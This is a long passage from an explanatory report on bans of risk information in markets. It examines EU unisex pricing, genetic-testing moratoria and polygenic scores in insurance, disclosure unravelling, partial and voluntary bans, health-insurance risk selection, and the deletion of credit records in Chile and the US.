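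They conclude that unisex pricing did not cause the shift in demand that adverse selection would produce. Their evidence is too narrow to support this, because they studied only what people chose within a contract, and selection can also affect who buys one. The share of women among buyers of the affected contracts rose by 35% in ordinary policies and 41% in occupational pensions. Adverse selection theory predicts this increase, because women tend to live longer and so cost insurers more when a contract pays a lifelong income.

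Jaspersen and colleagues do not conclude that better prices led more women to buy annuities, because women's incomes and employment were also growing, and the salespeople who sell most annuities may have changed whom they approached. But between 2008 and 2012 women's incomes grew by 9.4% and men's by 6.9%, a difference that seems too small to explain an increase of more than a third on its own. It remains possible that many more women bought annuities because the price had improved, while everyone who bought one chose less protection.

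The insurer replaced the separate male and female life expectancies in its price formula with a single value between them, and charged everyone the same price per unit of protection. It did not offer the separating contracts that the Rothschild-Stiglitz model predicts.

### Why no collapse appeared

None of these studies records a market that closed or lost most of its customers, partly because men and women differ only moderately in risk. In an example from the European Commission, an 18-year-old man pays €1,200 a year for car insurance and a woman with the same car pays €900. With equal numbers of men and women, a unisex price of €1,050 would raise her premium by 17%. In theoretical models where the market collapses, the safest customers face a price several times their expected cost.

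Because car insurance was compulsory, a woman who found the new price too high could not legally drive without it. She could reduce her cover, for example by insuring only the damage she might do to others, or put off buying a car, as Oxera expected some young women to do. Comparison-site averages would not show either response, because they record the cover people ask for rather than what they would have bought at the old price, and a woman who puts off driving doesn't ask for a quote.

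The ban's effect on prices is hard to measure because it reached every insurer on the same day, so most markets have no comparison group. Riester contracts were an exception. Countries that already had unisex car insurance could in principle provide another comparison, but when Oxera looked for evidence from them in 2010, it found no data that tracked their premiums. Other reforms make the ban's effect on UK annuities hard to isolate. In 2011 the government loosened the rules that pushed savers into annuities, and in 2015 it removed most of those that remained, so a man who didn't buy one may simply have preferred to keep his money.

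Both German studies also end in 2014, when many customers still held contracts signed under the old rules. A German man who took out private health insurance in 2011 could keep a price based on his sex as long as he kept that contract. The full effect on the private pool would appear only as such customers left or died, which could take decades.

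## What have genetic-testing moratoria done to insurance markets?

Most restrictions on genetic tests came before many people had taken a test and before insurers relied on the results, whereas the EU's ban on pricing by sex ended a long-standing practice. Nobody has recorded an insurance market collapsing under a genetic-testing restriction. But withholding information that few people have puts little strain on a market, and this information is becoming more common as tests get cheaper and more accurate.

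Most of the rules concern predictive tests, which estimate the risk that someone without symptoms will develop a disease. Diagnostic tests confirm or rule out a condition that a doctor already suspects, and insurers can usually still ask about diagnosed illnesses.

### The rules in late 2026

| | Form | Insurance covered | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, since 2018 | Code agreed with insurers, replacing a moratorium | Life, critical illness, income protection, health | Huntington's test, for life cover above £500,000 |
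| Australia, 2019 to October 2026 | Industry moratorium | Life insurers' products | Any test, if total cover exceeded a limit |
| Australia, since 8 October 2026 | Law | Life insurers' products | None based on the size of the policy |
| Canada, since 2017 | Law | All insurance, and other goods and services | None for life insurers |
| United States, since 2008 | Federal law | Health | Life, disability and long-term care insurers may use results unless a state forbids it |

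The British Code has no end date. Insurers promise never to press anyone to take a test, and they ignore results that people obtained only by taking part in research. They may ask the government to let them use more predictive tests, but the only one now allowed is for Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder. *Code on Genetic Testing and Insurance* (2026), a UK government review of the agreement, reports that no insurer has applied to add another test in more than 20 years and that 93% of life policies sold in 2024 were below the £500,000 limit.

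Australia's moratorium restricted insurers less. They could ask for any genetic test result from somebody who wanted more than A$500,000 of cover for death or permanent disability, A$200,000 for critical illness, or A$4,000 a month for lost income. The new law applies to any amount of cover. Regulation Tomorrow's *Protecting genetic information is no joke* (2026) explains that an insurer now commits an offence by seeking or using a genetic test result when deciding whether to insure somebody and on what terms. Even asking for a person's complete medical records can break the law if they might contain a result. An insurer also cannot refuse a claim because the customer did not disclose a test. *Genetic testing ban for life insurers now in force* (Cueto, 2026) puts the maximum penalty at A$1.65 million.

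Canada's law is broader still. It bars anyone from demanding a genetic test or its result as a condition of a contract or of supplying goods or services, according to *The Impact of Genetic Testing on Life Insurance Mortality* (Lombardo, 2018). Offenders risk fines of up to C$1 million and five years in prison. Canadian insurers and actuaries asked for an exception for life insurance, and Parliament refused.

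British and Australian insurers may still ask which diseases run in an applicant's family, so these rules remove less information than they seem to.

### What insurers and regulators have seen

The case that moratoriums have done little harm rests mostly on the absence of complaints. Hoy and Durnin (2012), in *The Potential Economic Impact of a Ban on the Use of Genetic Information*, a report for Canada's privacy commissioner, noted that many European countries already kept test results from life insurers without apparent significant harm. The UK government reports that British insurers are largely content with the Code and feel sufficiently protected. Australian life insurers welcomed the new law there, according to a statement listed in Progress Educational Trust's *Australia bans life insurance providers from using genetic data to restrict coverage*.

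The most telling of these facts is that British insurers haven't applied to use more tests. An insurer losing money to well-informed customers would have a reason to apply. This evidence isn't conclusive, because an application would attract bad publicity and has to go through at least four independent experts. Insurers may also avoid complaining about the voluntary Code because they prefer it to a law like Canada's.

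None of this measures an effect on premiums, sales or claims, and no published study appears to have compared any of them before and after one of these rules. Canada would be a natural place for such a study because its law took effect on a single date and its actuaries had published a forecast of large premium increases. But a life insurance policy can run for 50 years at a price fixed at the start, so most of the extra claims would not have been made yet.

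The rules also make their effects harder to measure. Lombardo points out that an insurer barred from recording who has taken a test cannot check whether those customers claim more often. British insurers count the results that applicants disclose. Predictive results rose from 1,410 in 2010 to 2,700 in 2024, and diagnostic results from 1,474 to 5,013. But someone who buys insurance because of a bad predictive result has no reason to disclose it, so the count probably misses the people who matter most for adverse selection.

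### Why forecasts range from 0.1% to 50%

Without measurements, the debate has relied on actuarial models, whose estimates differ enormously. The Canadian Institute of Actuaries' *Genetic Testing and Insurance* (2014) publicised research by Bob Howard, a former president of the institute. He estimated that a ban could raise premiums for term insurance (life cover for a fixed number of years) by 30% for men and 50% for women. An earlier British model by the actuary Angus Macdonald put the cost at about 0.1% of premium income.

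Most of the gap comes from assumptions about how many people know they are at high risk and how much insurance they buy. Hoy and Durnin illustrate the second point with a market split equally between people with a 3% and a 5% chance of dying within ten years. If everybody buys the same amount, insurers break even at $4,000 per $100,000 of cover, but if the high-risk people buy three times as much as the others, the break-even price rises to $4,500.

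The same arithmetic works for any mix of customers. Let f be the share of people who know they carry a dangerous variant, k the amount of cover they buy for every unit that other people buy, and m their expected claims per unit of cover, as a multiple of other people's. Compared with a market where carriers pay their own price, a ban raises everybody else's price by

f × k × (m − 1) / (1 − f + f × k)

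If carriers' expected claims are five times as high as other people's, the increases are:

| Share who know they are carriers | Same cover as others | Four times as much cover |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 4% | 16% |

A single rare condition can barely change the price of life insurance. By Lombardo's figures, about 1 person in 900 carries a harmful BRCA variant. Three-quarters of female carriers will eventually have 3.5 times the normal death rate because of breast cancer, so the average for all female carriers is about 2.9 times the normal rate. Even if every female carrier knew her status and bought four times as much life insurance as other women, the price for women would rise by less than 1%.

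In his model, Macdonald assumed that people with bad results bought normal amounts of insurance and that insurers could still use family history. When insurers could not use family history either, the cost rose to between 0.4% and 0.8% of premiums. Even when he assumed stronger adverse selection in a small market, the cost was just over 2%. Hoy and Durnin cite a later report in which Macdonald puts the likely upper bound for all single-gene disorders together at 3%.

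Lombardo, who worked for the reinsurer Munich Re, adapted Howard's model to the United States for the Society of Actuaries. It covers 13 inherited conditions, which together affect about 1 person in 120. His calculation for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle, shows how the assumptions combine:

1. The US has 320 million people, and 47% of them are aged 20 to 54.
2. One in 30 takes a genetic test each year, and 1 in 500 of those tested has the condition's variant.
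3. Of these, 75% apply for life insurance.
4. Insurers turn down 5% of them for unrelated reasons and detect the extra risk in 25% of the rest.

That leaves about 5,300 policies a year. For all 13 conditions, the total is 19,319, sold alongside 10 million ordinary policies.

These 19,319 policies are only 0.2% of the total, yet they raise claims on new business by 4.4% to 7.4%. One reason is that they are large. Lombardo assumed that people with bad results bought $700,000 of cover, compared with an average of about $165,000. Another is that buyers keep them longer. He assumed that 0.5% of the carriers who later fall ill give up their policies each year, compared with 6.3% of ordinary customers. After 20 years, leaving deaths aside, 90% of those carriers would still be insured, but only 27% of ordinary customers. If insurers could not use family history either, claims would rise by 5.7% to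 9.5%.

The increase is larger for women (8.6% to 14.6%) than for men (2.7% to 4.5%). Women hold only a third of the ordinary cover and have lower death rates, so the same number of extra deaths is a larger proportion of their claims. The breast cancer variants also add only women to the model.

Howard's results were higher partly because he did not restrict the new applicants to people aged 20 to 54. He estimated that people with positive tests would account for 12% of all claims. He also estimated that insured deaths would rise by 36% for men and 58% for women, but these figures apply only to ages 20 to 60, when few people die and a small number of extra deaths makes a large percentage difference.

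The two assumptions that matter most have little evidence behind them. Lombardo took the testing rate from Howard and found no suitable data to check it. He chose the $700,000 figure because it would not alarm an underwriter. Halving both would cut the extra claims by three-quarters, to between about 1% and 2% of new business.

Combining mass testing with high disease risks in a model may cause another problem. According to *Genomics and insurance in the United Kingdom* (2024), doctors used to offer tests mainly to people with a personal or family history of a condition, and a worrying variant found in this group was much more likely to be medically relevant. A model that takes its disease risks from such families will overstate the danger to carriers whom wider testing finds by chance.

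Limits on policy size reduce extra claims by holding down k. In Lombardo's model, extra claims are proportional to the amount that carriers buy, so letting insurers ask for test results on policies above $350,000 would roughly halve extra claims if carriers stayed below the limit. The British and old Australian limits apply to a person's total cover, so buying several small policies should not get round them. But the British limit now affects only Huntington's disease, and Australia has abolished its limits, so carriers of other variants can buy as much as an insurer will sell them.

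### How people respond to bad news

The models also assume that people act on what they learn, and there is good evidence that they do in at least one market, long-term care insurance, which pays for nursing homes or help with daily life. *Genetic prediction and adverse selection* (Azevedo, Beauchamp and Karlsson Linnér, 2024) summarises three American studies of this market. Oster and colleagues (2010) found that carriers of the Huntington's variant were five times as likely as other people to own a policy. Zick and colleagues (2005) and Taylor and colleagues (2010) studied APOE4, a variant that doubles or triples the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Carriers were up to 5.76 times as likely to buy a policy or plan to buy one.

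The federal ban does not cover long-term care insurance, so these figures indicate how strongly people might respond if insurers could not use the information, not the effects of an actual ban. The APOE figure is weaker evidence because some people who plan to buy insurance never do.

The response is similar in both cases, but a fairly weak predictor that many people carry can raise prices more than a very strong one that is rare. Huntington's disease affects fewer than 1 person in 10,000. Even if carriers bought five times as much cover as others and cost ten times as much per unit, the formula above gives a price increase of less than half a percent. Roughly a quarter of people of European descent have at least one copy of APOE4. If they all knew, bought five times as much cover and cost 50% more per unit to insure, the price for everybody else would rise by 31%.

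Life insurance may not produce the same response. Long-term care insurance protects the buyer herself, but a life policy benefits the people she leaves behind, so a single person with a bad result may not want one. Lombardo assumed that three-quarters of carriers would apply for more than four times the average cover. That goes well beyond what the long-term care studies found, since they measured whether people had or wanted a policy, not how large it was.

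### The decision to take a test

A ban also changes who learns their risk. Without one, a woman whose mother had breast cancer may decline a BRCA test to protect her access to life insurance, and so miss medical benefits such as earlier and more frequent mammograms. But she also has no private information to use against an insurer. With a ban, she can take the test, get better care and buy more insurance if the result is bad.

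Adverse selection without a ban is a poor guide to adverse selection with one, because without a ban some people who would have used their test results never get tested. A model that holds the testing rate fixed leaves this out, so a ban may cause more adverse selection than the model predicts. But part of the increase would come from people who are healthier because they took a test.

It is unclear how many people avoid or delay genetic testing because they fear insurance discrimination. Hoy and Durnin cite a survey in which 84% of genetic counselling professionals raised such discrimination as a risk of testing, so patients do hear about it. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *New protections end genetic discrimination in life insurance* calls the threat "a powerful disincentive", but it gives no number, and the Commission is not neutral because it supports the reform. The UK government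 has only anecdotes about people delaying tests because of insurance, and has promised to gather systematic evidence before its next review in 2028.

Insurance is probably not the main reason people decline genetic tests for diseases that nobody can prevent, because many people do not want to know the result. Hoy and Durnin quote a review of clinics in Britain and Vancouver that offered free, anonymous tests to people at risk. Only 9% to 20% asked for one, even though no insurer could have traced the results. A ban should therefore have more effect on testing for conditions such as inherited breast cancer, where a result can change a patient's treatment.

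Because a test result is permanent and a moratorium may be temporary, someone who takes a test at 25 has to think about the rules that will apply when she buys a house or has children. Limits on the size of policies a moratorium covers add to the uncertainty, since she may not know how much cover she will eventually want. These limits protect insurers from very large purchases, but they also weaken the reassurance that a moratorium is supposed to give.

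Australia's experience fits this reasoning. Researchers on Monash University's A-GLIMMER project monitored the industry moratorium and concluded in June 2023 that it was inadequate to prevent genetic discrimination in life insurance, according to Regulation Tomorrow. The government held two public consultations and then legislated. The finding is good evidence that a voluntary rule with exceptions left a problem unsolved, but it does not show how many more people will take tests under the new law, which has been in force for only two months.

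More testing could reduce some claims. Life insurers gain when a carrier has a tumour removed early and lives longer. Critical illness insurers may not, because their policies pay a lump sum on diagnosis, and closer monitoring can bring that diagnosis forward. New treatments may also change which test results matter to insurers. The UK government mentions an early trial of a gene therapy that slowed Huntington's disease by 75% on average over three years. If that result holds up, the Huntington's test, the only predictive test British insurers can ask for, would become a weaker predictor of how long an applicant will live.

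### Predicting common diseases

The reassuring estimates all concern rare variants with large effects. Most common diseases depend on many variants, each with a tiny effect. Hoy and Durnin argued in 2012 that information about these variants would not cause serious adverse selection any time soon, because no single variant would lead anyone to buy a huge amount of insurance. They added that the question might need revisiting as the science improved.

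Polygenic scores are the main reason to re-examine the effects of genetic-testing moratoria. A score adds up the small effects of a million or more genetic variants to estimate a person's risk of a disease. Companies already sell them, often for less than $150. Current scores explain about 10% of the variation in people's underlying risk of prostate cancer and 2.5% for coronary artery disease. These percentages should rise as researchers gather more data, but they can't exceed heritability, the share of variation in risk that genes account for.

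Azevedo and colleagues estimated what would happen to critical illness insurance if customers knew their genetic risk scores and insurers could not use them. They used genetic data and medical records from the UK Biobank research project, which covers about 500,000 people. They modelled a policy bought at 35 that pays out if a covered disease appears by 65. Insurers in the model see age, weight, smoking, family history and other ordinary risk factors, and charge one price to everybody whose predicted risk is within 25% of the average. The researchers then estimated how much risk still varies among these customers once they know their scores.

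They measured this with Hendren's implicit tax, the markup a customer faces when she shares a price with everyone at least as risky as she is. The table gives the lowest tax for any customer outside the riskiest fifth. Hendren found that this minimum ranged from 7% to 35% in working markets and from 43% to 83% among people insurers turned away.

| Policy covers | No genetic information | Current scores | Future scores, low estimate | Future scores, high estimate |
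|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease | 6% | 18% | 65% | 134% |
| Breast cancer | 7% | 37% | 58% | 110% |
| Prostate cancer | 6% | 60% | 87% | 427% |
| Six diseases, men | 9% | 31% | 54% | 244% |
| Six diseases, women | 9% | 27% | 46% | 146% |

The low estimate for future scores counts only the heritability that researchers can trace to commonly measured variants, and the high one uses estimates from twin studies. The last two rows matter most because real policies usually cover many illnesses. Bundling illnesses narrows the differences in risk between buyers, since somebody with a high risk of one disease may have a low risk of another. Both bundles stay within the range of working markets with current scores, but even the low estimates for future scores put them in the range where insurers have refused to sell. A man at the 5th percentile of risk would then have an 8% chance of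 a claim and pay the same price as a man at the 95th percentile, who would have a 50% chance.

The implicit tax measures only the spread of risk, so Azevedo and colleagues also modeled supply and demand for a policy covering heart conditions. They used survey estimates of how cautious people are and set up the model so that 30% of people bought the policy when nobody knew their scores. The share fell to 21% when people knew their current scores and to zero when they knew either version of the future scores.

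These projections show what could happen in a future market where every customer knows her score, combines it correctly with her other risk factors and acts on it. If only 10% of customers knew their scores, there would be little adverse selection however accurate the scores became. If half knew, the bundled policies would be just below the danger range on the low estimate and inside it on the high one. Azevedo and colleagues don't say when the scores will reach either level of accuracy. Their data also cover only people of European ancestry, for whom scores currently work best.

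Insurers' other information could also improve and capture some of what genetic scores reveal. Azevedo and colleagues think this is unlikely to help much, because long-range predictions from ordinary medical data have improved slowly. The formulas doctors use predict heart disease about as well now as they did in the late 1990s. Many blood tests become informative only once a disease has begun, while a genetic score is available from birth.

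Other researchers have reached different conclusions, mainly because they studied different kinds of test. Earlier actuarial models mostly used single genes or a handful of variants and often predicted little adverse selection. Macdonald and McIvor, in *Modelling adverse selection in the presence of a common genetic disorder*, were among the first to model many genes acting together, in their case on breast cancer. A more recent simulation of critical illness insurance, *A simulation study for multifactorial genetic disorders*, supports Azevedo and colleagues on what drives the result. The accuracy of the scores affected premiums most, and the share of people who knew their scores also had a substantial effect.

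Life insurance looks less exposed. Twin studies suggest that genes account for only about a quarter of the variation in adult lifespan, and current genetic scores predict lifespan poorly. Still, *Genetic risk scores in life insurance underwriting* reports that a set of scores could identify people whose median lifespan was 2.6 years shorter, after adjusting for the information insurers normally have.

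How soon this matters depends largely on how many people learn their risk scores, and British public policy is increasing that number. Our Future Health, a partly government-funded research programme, aims to recruit up to 5 million adults, nearly a tenth of the adult population, and will offer them their scores. By June 2025 it had fully recruited 1.4 million. The health service plans to test scores that combine genetic and lifestyle data, first for heart disease and later for diabetes, breast cancer and other conditions. Under the Code, insurers cannot ask for results that people obtain only through research, and they could use scores from ordinary care only if the government agreed to add them to the list.

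## What happens when a ban has gaps?

Any of several gaps can undo a ban. Some rules forbid insurers from asking for a fact but let them use it if a customer volunteers it. Others cover only some of the firms in a market, or only the price they charge.

### When customers can volunteer the signal

Suppose a law bars car insurers from asking for a fact that reveals drivers' risk, but lets drivers volunteer proof of it. Drivers fall into four groups of equal size, with expected costs of $200, $400, $600 and $800 a year. Every driver knows which group they are in, and all must buy insurance. Insurers start by charging everyone the break-even price of $500.

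1. Drivers who cost $200 gain most from showing their proof, so they do it first and pay $200. The average cost of the rest rises to $600, and so does the price.
2. Drivers who cost $400 now save $200 by showing theirs. The price for the rest rises to $700.
3. Drivers who cost $600 had no reason to come forward at $500, which was less than their cost. At $700 they do.
4. Only drivers who cost $800 are left, and they pay $800.

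Everyone ends up paying what they would have paid without a ban. Sanford Grossman (1981) and Paul Milgrom (1981), the latter in *Good News and Bad News*, made the underlying argument about sellers who know the quality of their goods. A buyer who sees no evidence of quality should assume the worst, because any seller with better evidence would have shown it.

Economists call this process unravelling, the same word they use for a death spiral, in which low-risk customers go without insurance and the market collapses. Here everybody stays insured, but the ban has no effect.

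The process stops early if disclosure is burdensome. Suppose drivers will prove their risk only if it saves them more than $150, enough to make up for the expense, time or lost privacy. Drivers who cost $200 still come forward, and so do those who cost $400 once the price for silent drivers reaches $600. That price then rises to $700, but drivers who cost $600 would save only $100 by disclosing, so the two riskiest groups remain pooled. Disclosure also fails if customers can fake the proof, or if insurers will not lower the price for it.

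Another obstacle is that some customers may have nothing to disclose. Suppose half the drivers have never taken the test that reveals their group, and insurers cannot tell them from drivers who are hiding a bad result. After the tested drivers who cost $200 or $400 disclose their results, the price for the rest is only $567, so those who know they cost $600 stay silent. This may not last, because an untested driver can hide a bad result and save at least $167 with a good one, which makes a cheap test worth taking. As more drivers take it, the price for those who stay silent rises.

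Barring insurers from using the signal even when customers offer it prevents all this and preserves the subsidy to high-risk customers. But low-risk customers can then avoid the common price only by buying less cover or none. If the law bars insurers only from asking for the signal, low-risk customers have less reason to leave, but high-risk customers may get no subsidy.

The British Code on genetic testing, an agreement between the UK government and insurers, lies between these two rules. An insurer may take a volunteered result into account if it helps the applicant, but must ignore an unfavourable one unless the exception for Huntington's disease applies. A favourable result might, for example, rule out a disease that runs in the applicant's family. Legal & General's *Our Genetic Testing code of practice* tells applicants that the insurer is willing to consider a negative result when it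 sets the premium. Royal London's *Genetic testing* likewise lets clients choose whether to mention a favourable one.

This exception could start the disclosure process among people with a family history, but probably not while few of them take tests. A child of someone with Huntington's disease has a 50% chance of inheriting it. If 20 out of 100 such people have taken the test, about 10 can show a good result. Of the other 90, about 50 are carriers, so the share of carriers among those who show no result is 56%, only slightly above the original 50%. If all 100 had taken the test, everyone who stayed silent would be a carrier.

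The Code's wording would allow an insurer to reward any favourable result. The UK government's 2026 review describes a narrower practice, in which volunteered results only offset a bad family history. This difference will matter more as polygenic scores spread. If insurers gave discounts for low scores to people with no family history, customers with average scores would soon have a reason to disclose theirs. The review does not give the number of results reported to insurers that have lowered a premium.

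### Drivers who agree to be monitored

Car insurance provides better evidence on how much customers disclose, because an insurer cannot record how people drive unless they let it. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studied a large American insurer that invited new customers to plug a device into their cars for up to six months to record mileage, night driving, high speed and harsh braking. Customers who agreed got an immediate discount averaging 4.6%. Their renewal price then depended on how they had driven. The average change was a 7% discount, but bad drivers could face a surcharge. The data covered more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016, and included the prices of the insurer's main rivals.

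Safer drivers were more likely to volunteer for monitoring. Part of their good record was a response to being watched, since they made about 30% fewer claims in a fully monitored period than they did afterwards. That response explained 64% of the difference between them and other customers. In the six months after the device was removed, they still made 22% fewer claims than unmonitored drivers. The fifth of monitored drivers with the best scores made 60% fewer claims than unmonitored drivers, and the fifth with the worst scores made 40% more.

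Yet disclosure did not spread, as only 10% to 20% of drivers completed the programme, and the insurer did not raise the price for the rest. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average driver would need to gain $93, or 12% of a year's premium, to accept monitoring, but discounts averaged only about 6% of the premium in the first year.

An insurer could also learn little from a driver's refusal to be monitored. In Jin and Vasserman's model, about 15% of eligible customers agreed to monitoring, and they were 21% safer than the others even before counting any effect of monitoring on their driving. A driver who declined was therefore only about 3% costlier than the average customer, and an insurer that charged such drivers much more would have lost them to its rivals. The model's most profitable policy combined a 2.7% surcharge with an immediate 22.1% discount, which would have raised the monitored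 share of the whole market only from 3.0% to 4.4%. Some state regulators also disliked any price increase, which gave the insurer a reason outside the model to avoid a surcharge.

Drivers gained $11.60 a year on average from the programme, and the insurer's profit rose by $7.90 per driver, while its rivals lost $6.20. Almost two-thirds of the net gain came from safer driving. Using signals that people cannot change, such as sex or a genetic variant, would not produce that part of the benefit.

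Until late 2016, no other insurer offered monitoring in the three states used for the model, so a driver without a device looked ordinary. Nine of the ten largest American insurers now offer it, according to Consumers' Checkbook's *Should You Let Your Insurer Invade Your Privacy*, usually with an immediate discount of 10% or 15%, and a few companies require it of every customer. In a 2025 survey reported by Life Insurance International, 27.6% of British consumers named privacy as a key concern about such policies. These figures do not show whether unmonitored drivers now pay more because they decline monitoring.

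How much customers disclose also depends on who may use the data. Jin and Vasserman simulated a rule that made the insurer share its driving data with rivals, who could then bid for the safest drivers. In the simulation, the insurer cut its immediate discount from 22.1% to 8.3%, and the share of the market that was monitored fell from 4.4% to 3.4%. Drivers were worse off than under the insurer's most profitable prices, but slightly better off than under the prices it actually charged.

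### When the rule binds only some firms

Suppose a law bars insurers from using the signal at all, but one company is exempt. In the market with four groups, the covered insurers charge $500. The exempt company offers $480 to drivers who cost $200 or $400, and they all switch. The covered insurers' average cost rises to $700. When they raise their price to $700, the exempt company offers the drivers who cost $600 a lower price, say $680, and they switch too, leaving the covered insurers with only the drivers who cost $800.

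If only one company is exempt, safe drivers can end up worse off than with no ban. If a covered insurer tried to attract them at $500, the exempt company could undercut it for the safer drivers and leave it with those who cost $600 or $800. Covered insurers therefore risk losing money at any price below $800, so the exempt company could charge a driver who costs $200 as much as $700. If several companies were exempt, competition between them would push that price back towards $200.

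An insurer with poor information wins a customer most easily when a better-informed rival does not want her, a problem known as the winner's curse. LAist's *There's another reason for high home insurance rates* quotes the economist Meredith Fowlie, who imagines competing against an insurer with detailed wildfire data: "The winner's curse here is the homes I'm winning." *How Are Insurance Markets Adapting to Climate Change* (Boomhower, Fowlie and colleagues, 2024) found that home insurers with simpler pricing methods charged relatively high prices in high-risk parts of the market or did not serve them at all. These insurers may also have differed in other ways, so the study shows what can happen when information is unequal but does not measure the effect of a partial ban.

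Less-informed insurers can survive if they have another advantage. *Competing under Information Heterogeneity* (Cosconati, Xin and colleagues, 2026) reports large differences in how precisely Italian car insurers rate risk. Xin's earlier summary of this research, in *Competing on Information in Selection Markets*, covered contracts from 2013 to 2021 and reported that the less accurate insurers tended to have more efficient cost structures. Lower expenses may let them keep some low-risk customers whom a better-informed rival would otherwise take.

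Customers' reluctance to switch also helps. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average driver passed up $284 a year by not switching insurers. An insurer that knows more than its customers may also choose not to use that knowledge. *Pretending Ignorance Is Bliss*, a theoretical study of such insurers, finds some equilibria in which their offers do not reveal what they know and different risks stay pooled.

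An exempt rival can attract customers without using the banned information if it sets prices in a different way. When the ban on pricing by sex made private health insurance more expensive for German men, they could stay in social health insurance, which bases premiums on income.

### What holds a voluntary pact together

Any member of a voluntary pact can become the exempt company by breaking the pact. In the earlier market of 1,000 drivers, an insurer that secretly used the signal could earn $60,000 a year until its rivals noticed. Insurers in a competitive market earn no extra profit by pooling risks, so they have little to lose if the pact ends. Members of a price-fixing cartel have more reason not to cheat, because they would lose future profits if the cartel broke up. A pact among these insurers therefore needs an outside penalty for cheating, or a signal that is hardly worth using.

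The British Code has had both. By the earlier calculation, an insurer that avoided everyone who knows they carry a rare, dangerous variant could cut its price by less than 2%, a small reward for the risk of being caught.

The Code is not legally binding, but insurers must follow it to belong to the Association of British Insurers. Each company's chief underwriter or head of compliance confirms every year that the company complies. Companies log every application in which a genetic test result appears, and report complaints to the association. Customers can also demand a written explanation of whether a predictive result affected the insurer's decision, to be provided within ten working days. These checks matter because rivals would find it hard to tell if a company was cheating.

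A pact also has to deal with firms outside the association. Most of them have signed the Code, according to the UK government. According to the Code, regulators are likely to refer to it when they judge the conduct of firms that have not signed. British insurers can see from Australia's example that a government may replace an unsatisfactory pact with a law.

Under the Code's terms, the agreement could break down if customers' private knowledge made it hard for insurers to offer affordable cover. It is therefore most likely to fail when genetic information becomes valuable enough for a ban to matter, as it might if polygenic scores became accurate and common. People who had bought policies under the agreement would keep its protection when they claimed.

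### When the rule covers only the price

If a ban covers only prices, every insurer has a reason to avoid costly customers, and can do so without refusing anybody. In the market with four groups, the common price is $500. Suppose an insurer's advertising attracted 40% of its customers from the safest group and 30%, 20% and 10% from the other three, in order of increasing risk. Its average cost would be $400, so it could undercut its rivals by up to $100 while charging all its customers the same price.

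When premiums are restricted, health insurers still have many ways to avoid customers who are likely to have high costs. *Scope and Incentives for Risk Selection in Health Insurance Markets* (van Kleef, Reuser and colleagues, 2024) compares nine markets with such restrictions. It describes how an insurer can leave out hospitals that appeal to people with a costly condition, or make patients pay more towards the drugs they need. An insurer can also advertise in young, healthy communities, respond slowly to enquiries from expensive regions, or withhold attractive supplementary cover from people it does not want. Regulators find some of these tactics hard to forbid, because insurers also choose hospitals and drugs to control costs or improve care.

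The Netherlands tries to reduce insurers' motive to avoid customers with high predicted costs. Dutch insurers must accept every applicant and charge everyone in a plan the same premium, and a central fund pays them more for customers with high predicted costs. Under the 2014 payment formula, an insurer would still lose an average of €331 a year on a person with a chronic condition and gain €152 on a person without one, according to calculations in *How can the regulator show evidence of (no) risk selection* (van de Ven, van Vliet and van Kleef, 2016). Without the payments, the loss on a person with a chronic condition would have been about five times as large.

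Van de Ven and colleagues used records on more than 16 million people and found significant risk selection at most Dutch insurers among customers who had switched. This does not prove that insurers set out to avoid sick people, since healthy people may have chosen cheaper plans with fewer hospitals. Either way, the healthy pay less towards the care of the sick than the regulator intended.

Patients can suffer even if no insurer has a healthier mix of customers than its rivals. Suppose the payments for people with diabetes are too low. An insurer known for excellent diabetes care would attract many of them, lose money and have to raise its premium. If every insurer avoids that reputation, diabetes care gets worse. But each insurer keeps an ordinary mix of customers, so a regulator who compared those mixes would miss the problem.

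## Do lending and hiring respond in the same way?

Lenders and employers routinely turn people away, so a ban can do harm even if no borrower or applicant chooses to leave. In insurance, the main danger is that low-risk customers find the common price too high and drop out. In hiring, employers who can no longer see applicants' records may stop calling someone with a clean record, even though she still wants the job.

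Lenders charge risky borrowers more, but only up to a point. A higher interest rate makes default more likely and may exceed a legal limit, so lenders also ration credit by refusing some applicants or capping what they can borrow. Suppose 80% of applicants have a 5% chance of defaulting, while the other 20% have defaulted before and have a 25% chance. A lender that pays 4% for its funds and loses the whole loan in a default breaks even at 9.5% interest on the first group and 38.7% on the second. If it can charge no more than 15%, it lends only to the first group.

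Now a law deletes the records of past defaults. The average chance of default is 9%, so the lender breaks even at 14.3% and can lend to everybody. But if the limit on interest were 12%, the lender would have lent to the first group before the deletion and to nobody afterwards. With a cutoff like this, losing a signal can let a whole group in or shut it out, depending on which side of the cutoff the average applicant falls.

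Employers also use a cutoff, because they have a limited number of jobs and seldom offer a candidate they doubt the same job at a lower wage. When they lack a fact about an applicant, they may judge her by the average for people who resemble her, which economists call statistical discrimination. An employer can do this without disliking the group, and may be right or badly wrong about its average. American law forbids employers to judge applicants by the average for their race, even if it is accurate.

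### Deleted credit records

In 2012 Chile made its credit bureaus stop reporting past defaults for 2.8 million people, 21% of the adult population. Andres Liberman, Christopher Neilson, Luis Opazo and Seth Zimmerman studied the results in *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion* (2018). They trained machine-learning models to predict default with and without the deleted records. The difference between the two predictions showed whose apparent risk had risen and whose had fallen. They compared how much each group borrowed from banks before and after the deletion.

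People whose predicted risk fell borrowed 11.8% more, and people whose predicted risk rose borrowed 6.4% less. Total borrowing fell by 3.5%. These figures are consistent only if the second group originally borrowed at least five times as much as the first.

Predicted risk rose most for poorer people who had not defaulted and had short borrowing histories. Without default records, banks had to rely on the other information they had about an applicant. Somebody who had been repaying a mortgage for ten years could still show that she was a reliable borrower, but a poorer person with one small loan now looked like many others who had defaulted.

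Chile's policy helped the poorer defaulters it was intended to help, but the harm fell largely on people of similar means who had paid their debts. Zimmerman's comment in Chicago Booth's *Why Wiping People's Credit History Hurts the Most Vulnerable* that often "policies that restrict information hurt the kinds of people you intend to help" therefore describes only part of what happened there.

A smaller deletion in the United States had a similar pattern. In 2017 the credit bureaus removed court judgments over unpaid debts and other public records, except bankruptcies, from consumers' reports. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* found that, a year later, people whose records were removed were 1.2 percentage points more likely to have a credit card and 0.5 points more likely to have a car loan. Among people who had never had a record, credit shifted from parts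 of the market where records had been common to parts where they had been rare. Lenders apparently began treating people with clean histories as average members of their part of the market.

### Race and machine learning in mortgage lending

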